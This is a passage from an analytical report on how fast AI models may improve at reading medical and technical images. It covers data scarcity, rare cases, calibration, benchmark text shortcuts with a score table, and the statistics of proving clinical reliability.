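That evidence comes from a company testing its own product, with its own staff checking the pass marks. Google's MedGemma models, which have medical training, also failed every sheet, so general medical data do not seem to be enough. Training can also be too narrow to help with other tasks. Hua and colleagues' training on printed words, for example, did not help with pictures of things. Specialised training may therefore close gaps one at a time, because each new type of image needs its own data.

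### Arguments for slow closing

The data may be hard to get. Datta and colleagues point out that public collections of chest X-rays, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, contain mostly common diseases with clear signs. They think such collections understate the difficulty of real radiology. Hospitals hold the harder cases, and patient privacy limits what they can share. Engineering drawings and laboratory images that belong to companies are probably hard to get too.

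Developers can still obtain private data by paying hospitals for access or working with them, and the ReXVQA benchmark already draws on X-rays from four American health systems. Scarcity would then make progress more expensive without preventing it. It could also make progress uneven, since companies have more reason to pay for chest X-rays than for images from a small scientific field.

Examples of rare cases are harder to obtain. If a malformation appears on one scan in 50,000, a collection of a million scans contains about 20 examples, and doubling that number requires another million scans. Models also had trouble with rare things on WorldVQA.

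An optimist can answer that radiologists also see few examples of a rare disease. They learn its signs from a textbook and recognise them later, and a language model has probably read the textbook. This works only if the model can match a written description to a picture, and many models lose accuracy at that step. Gemini 3 Pro's correct account of the nodule in the pregnant woman's cyst shows that a model can sometimes do it.

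The RadLE team puts more weight on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Many models gave wrong answers with high confidence on RadLE 2.0, and higher accuracy alone would not show a doctor which answers to check.

Yet calibration may be easier to improve than vision. Ahmed and colleagues taught models when to decline to answer without making them better at reading images, though the models also declined to answer questions about some good images. Similar training for difficult scans could close part of the gap on RadLE 2.0.

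Asadi and colleagues give a reason to doubt the progress reported so far, because models can answer many image questions from the text. Yuan and colleagues come to a similar view from their audit of 18 benchmarks. Besides the questions that needed no image, they found that 49.7% of all questions had become so easy that models averaged above 90% on them. On the questions that survived their filters, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8% across seven areas:

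| Area | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and text in images | 82.3% | 58.6% |
| Spatial understanding | 79.7% | 63.6% |
| Visual perception | 75.4% | 58.5% |
| Expert knowledge | 70.2% | 60.9% |
| Science and mathematics | 61.2% | 46.1% |
| Medicine | 58.0% | 46.6% |
| Visual logic | 40.4% | 25.8% |

Yuan and colleagues call visual logic a systematic weakness, but the low scores in that area partly reflect the choice of tests, which include the very hard ZeroBench.

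These results are compatible with real progress on images. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5 in all seven areas, by 9 to 24 points, even after the researchers had removed most questions that models could answer from text. Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the models, so text shortcuts seem to raise published scores more than they distort comparisons between models.

Finally, exams test only a small part of a job. The Japanese board exam, for example, does not test whether a candidate can find an abnormality among many normal images. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, argues more broadly that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

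As a counterexample, Epoch AI notes that respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than even these optimistic forecasters had expected. But this revenue comes from all uses of AI, including programming, so it does not show that anyone trusts a model to read scans.

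Researchers have also begun to test models on whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a Google DeepMind benchmark called Multimodal Knowledge Agent, in which models read architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans and produce what a professional would deliver. Rising scores on such tests would be stronger evidence against the objection than another exam result.

### Passing a test and being reliable

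Most of these arguments conflate the prediction that models will pass a particular benchmark with the prediction that they will be reliable enough for professional use in the ability it is meant to measure. The optimists' evidence is much stronger for the first prediction, because a benchmark counts as solved as soon as any one model, with any permitted tools, gets a high enough average score. Developers also know which tests attract attention and can train for them.

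Reliability requires more progress than matching radiologists does. On RadLE, going from 51% to the radiologists' 83% takes a gain of 1.55 in log-odds, and going from 83% to 99% takes another 3.0, about twice as much. If the pace of late 2025 had continued unchanged, models would have matched the radiologists in May 2026 but reached 99% only in April 2027. Radiologists do not score 99% on these cases either, so a 99% standard makes more sense for routine scans than for RadLE.

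A small exam could not confirm such reliability even if a model got everything right. A model with a true error rate of 5.8% would have a 5% chance of answering 50 independent cases without a mistake, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. An error rate of nearly 6% would therefore remain plausible after a perfect score on RadLE's 50 cases, and one of about 21% after a perfect score on its 13 X-rays alone.

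A hospital would need about 300 consecutive error-free cases to show with the same confidence that a model errs less than once in 100 cases. It would need another 300 for each type of case it wanted to check separately, such as small collapsed lungs. It would have to search about 15 million scans to find 300 examples of a disease that appears on one scan in 50,000.
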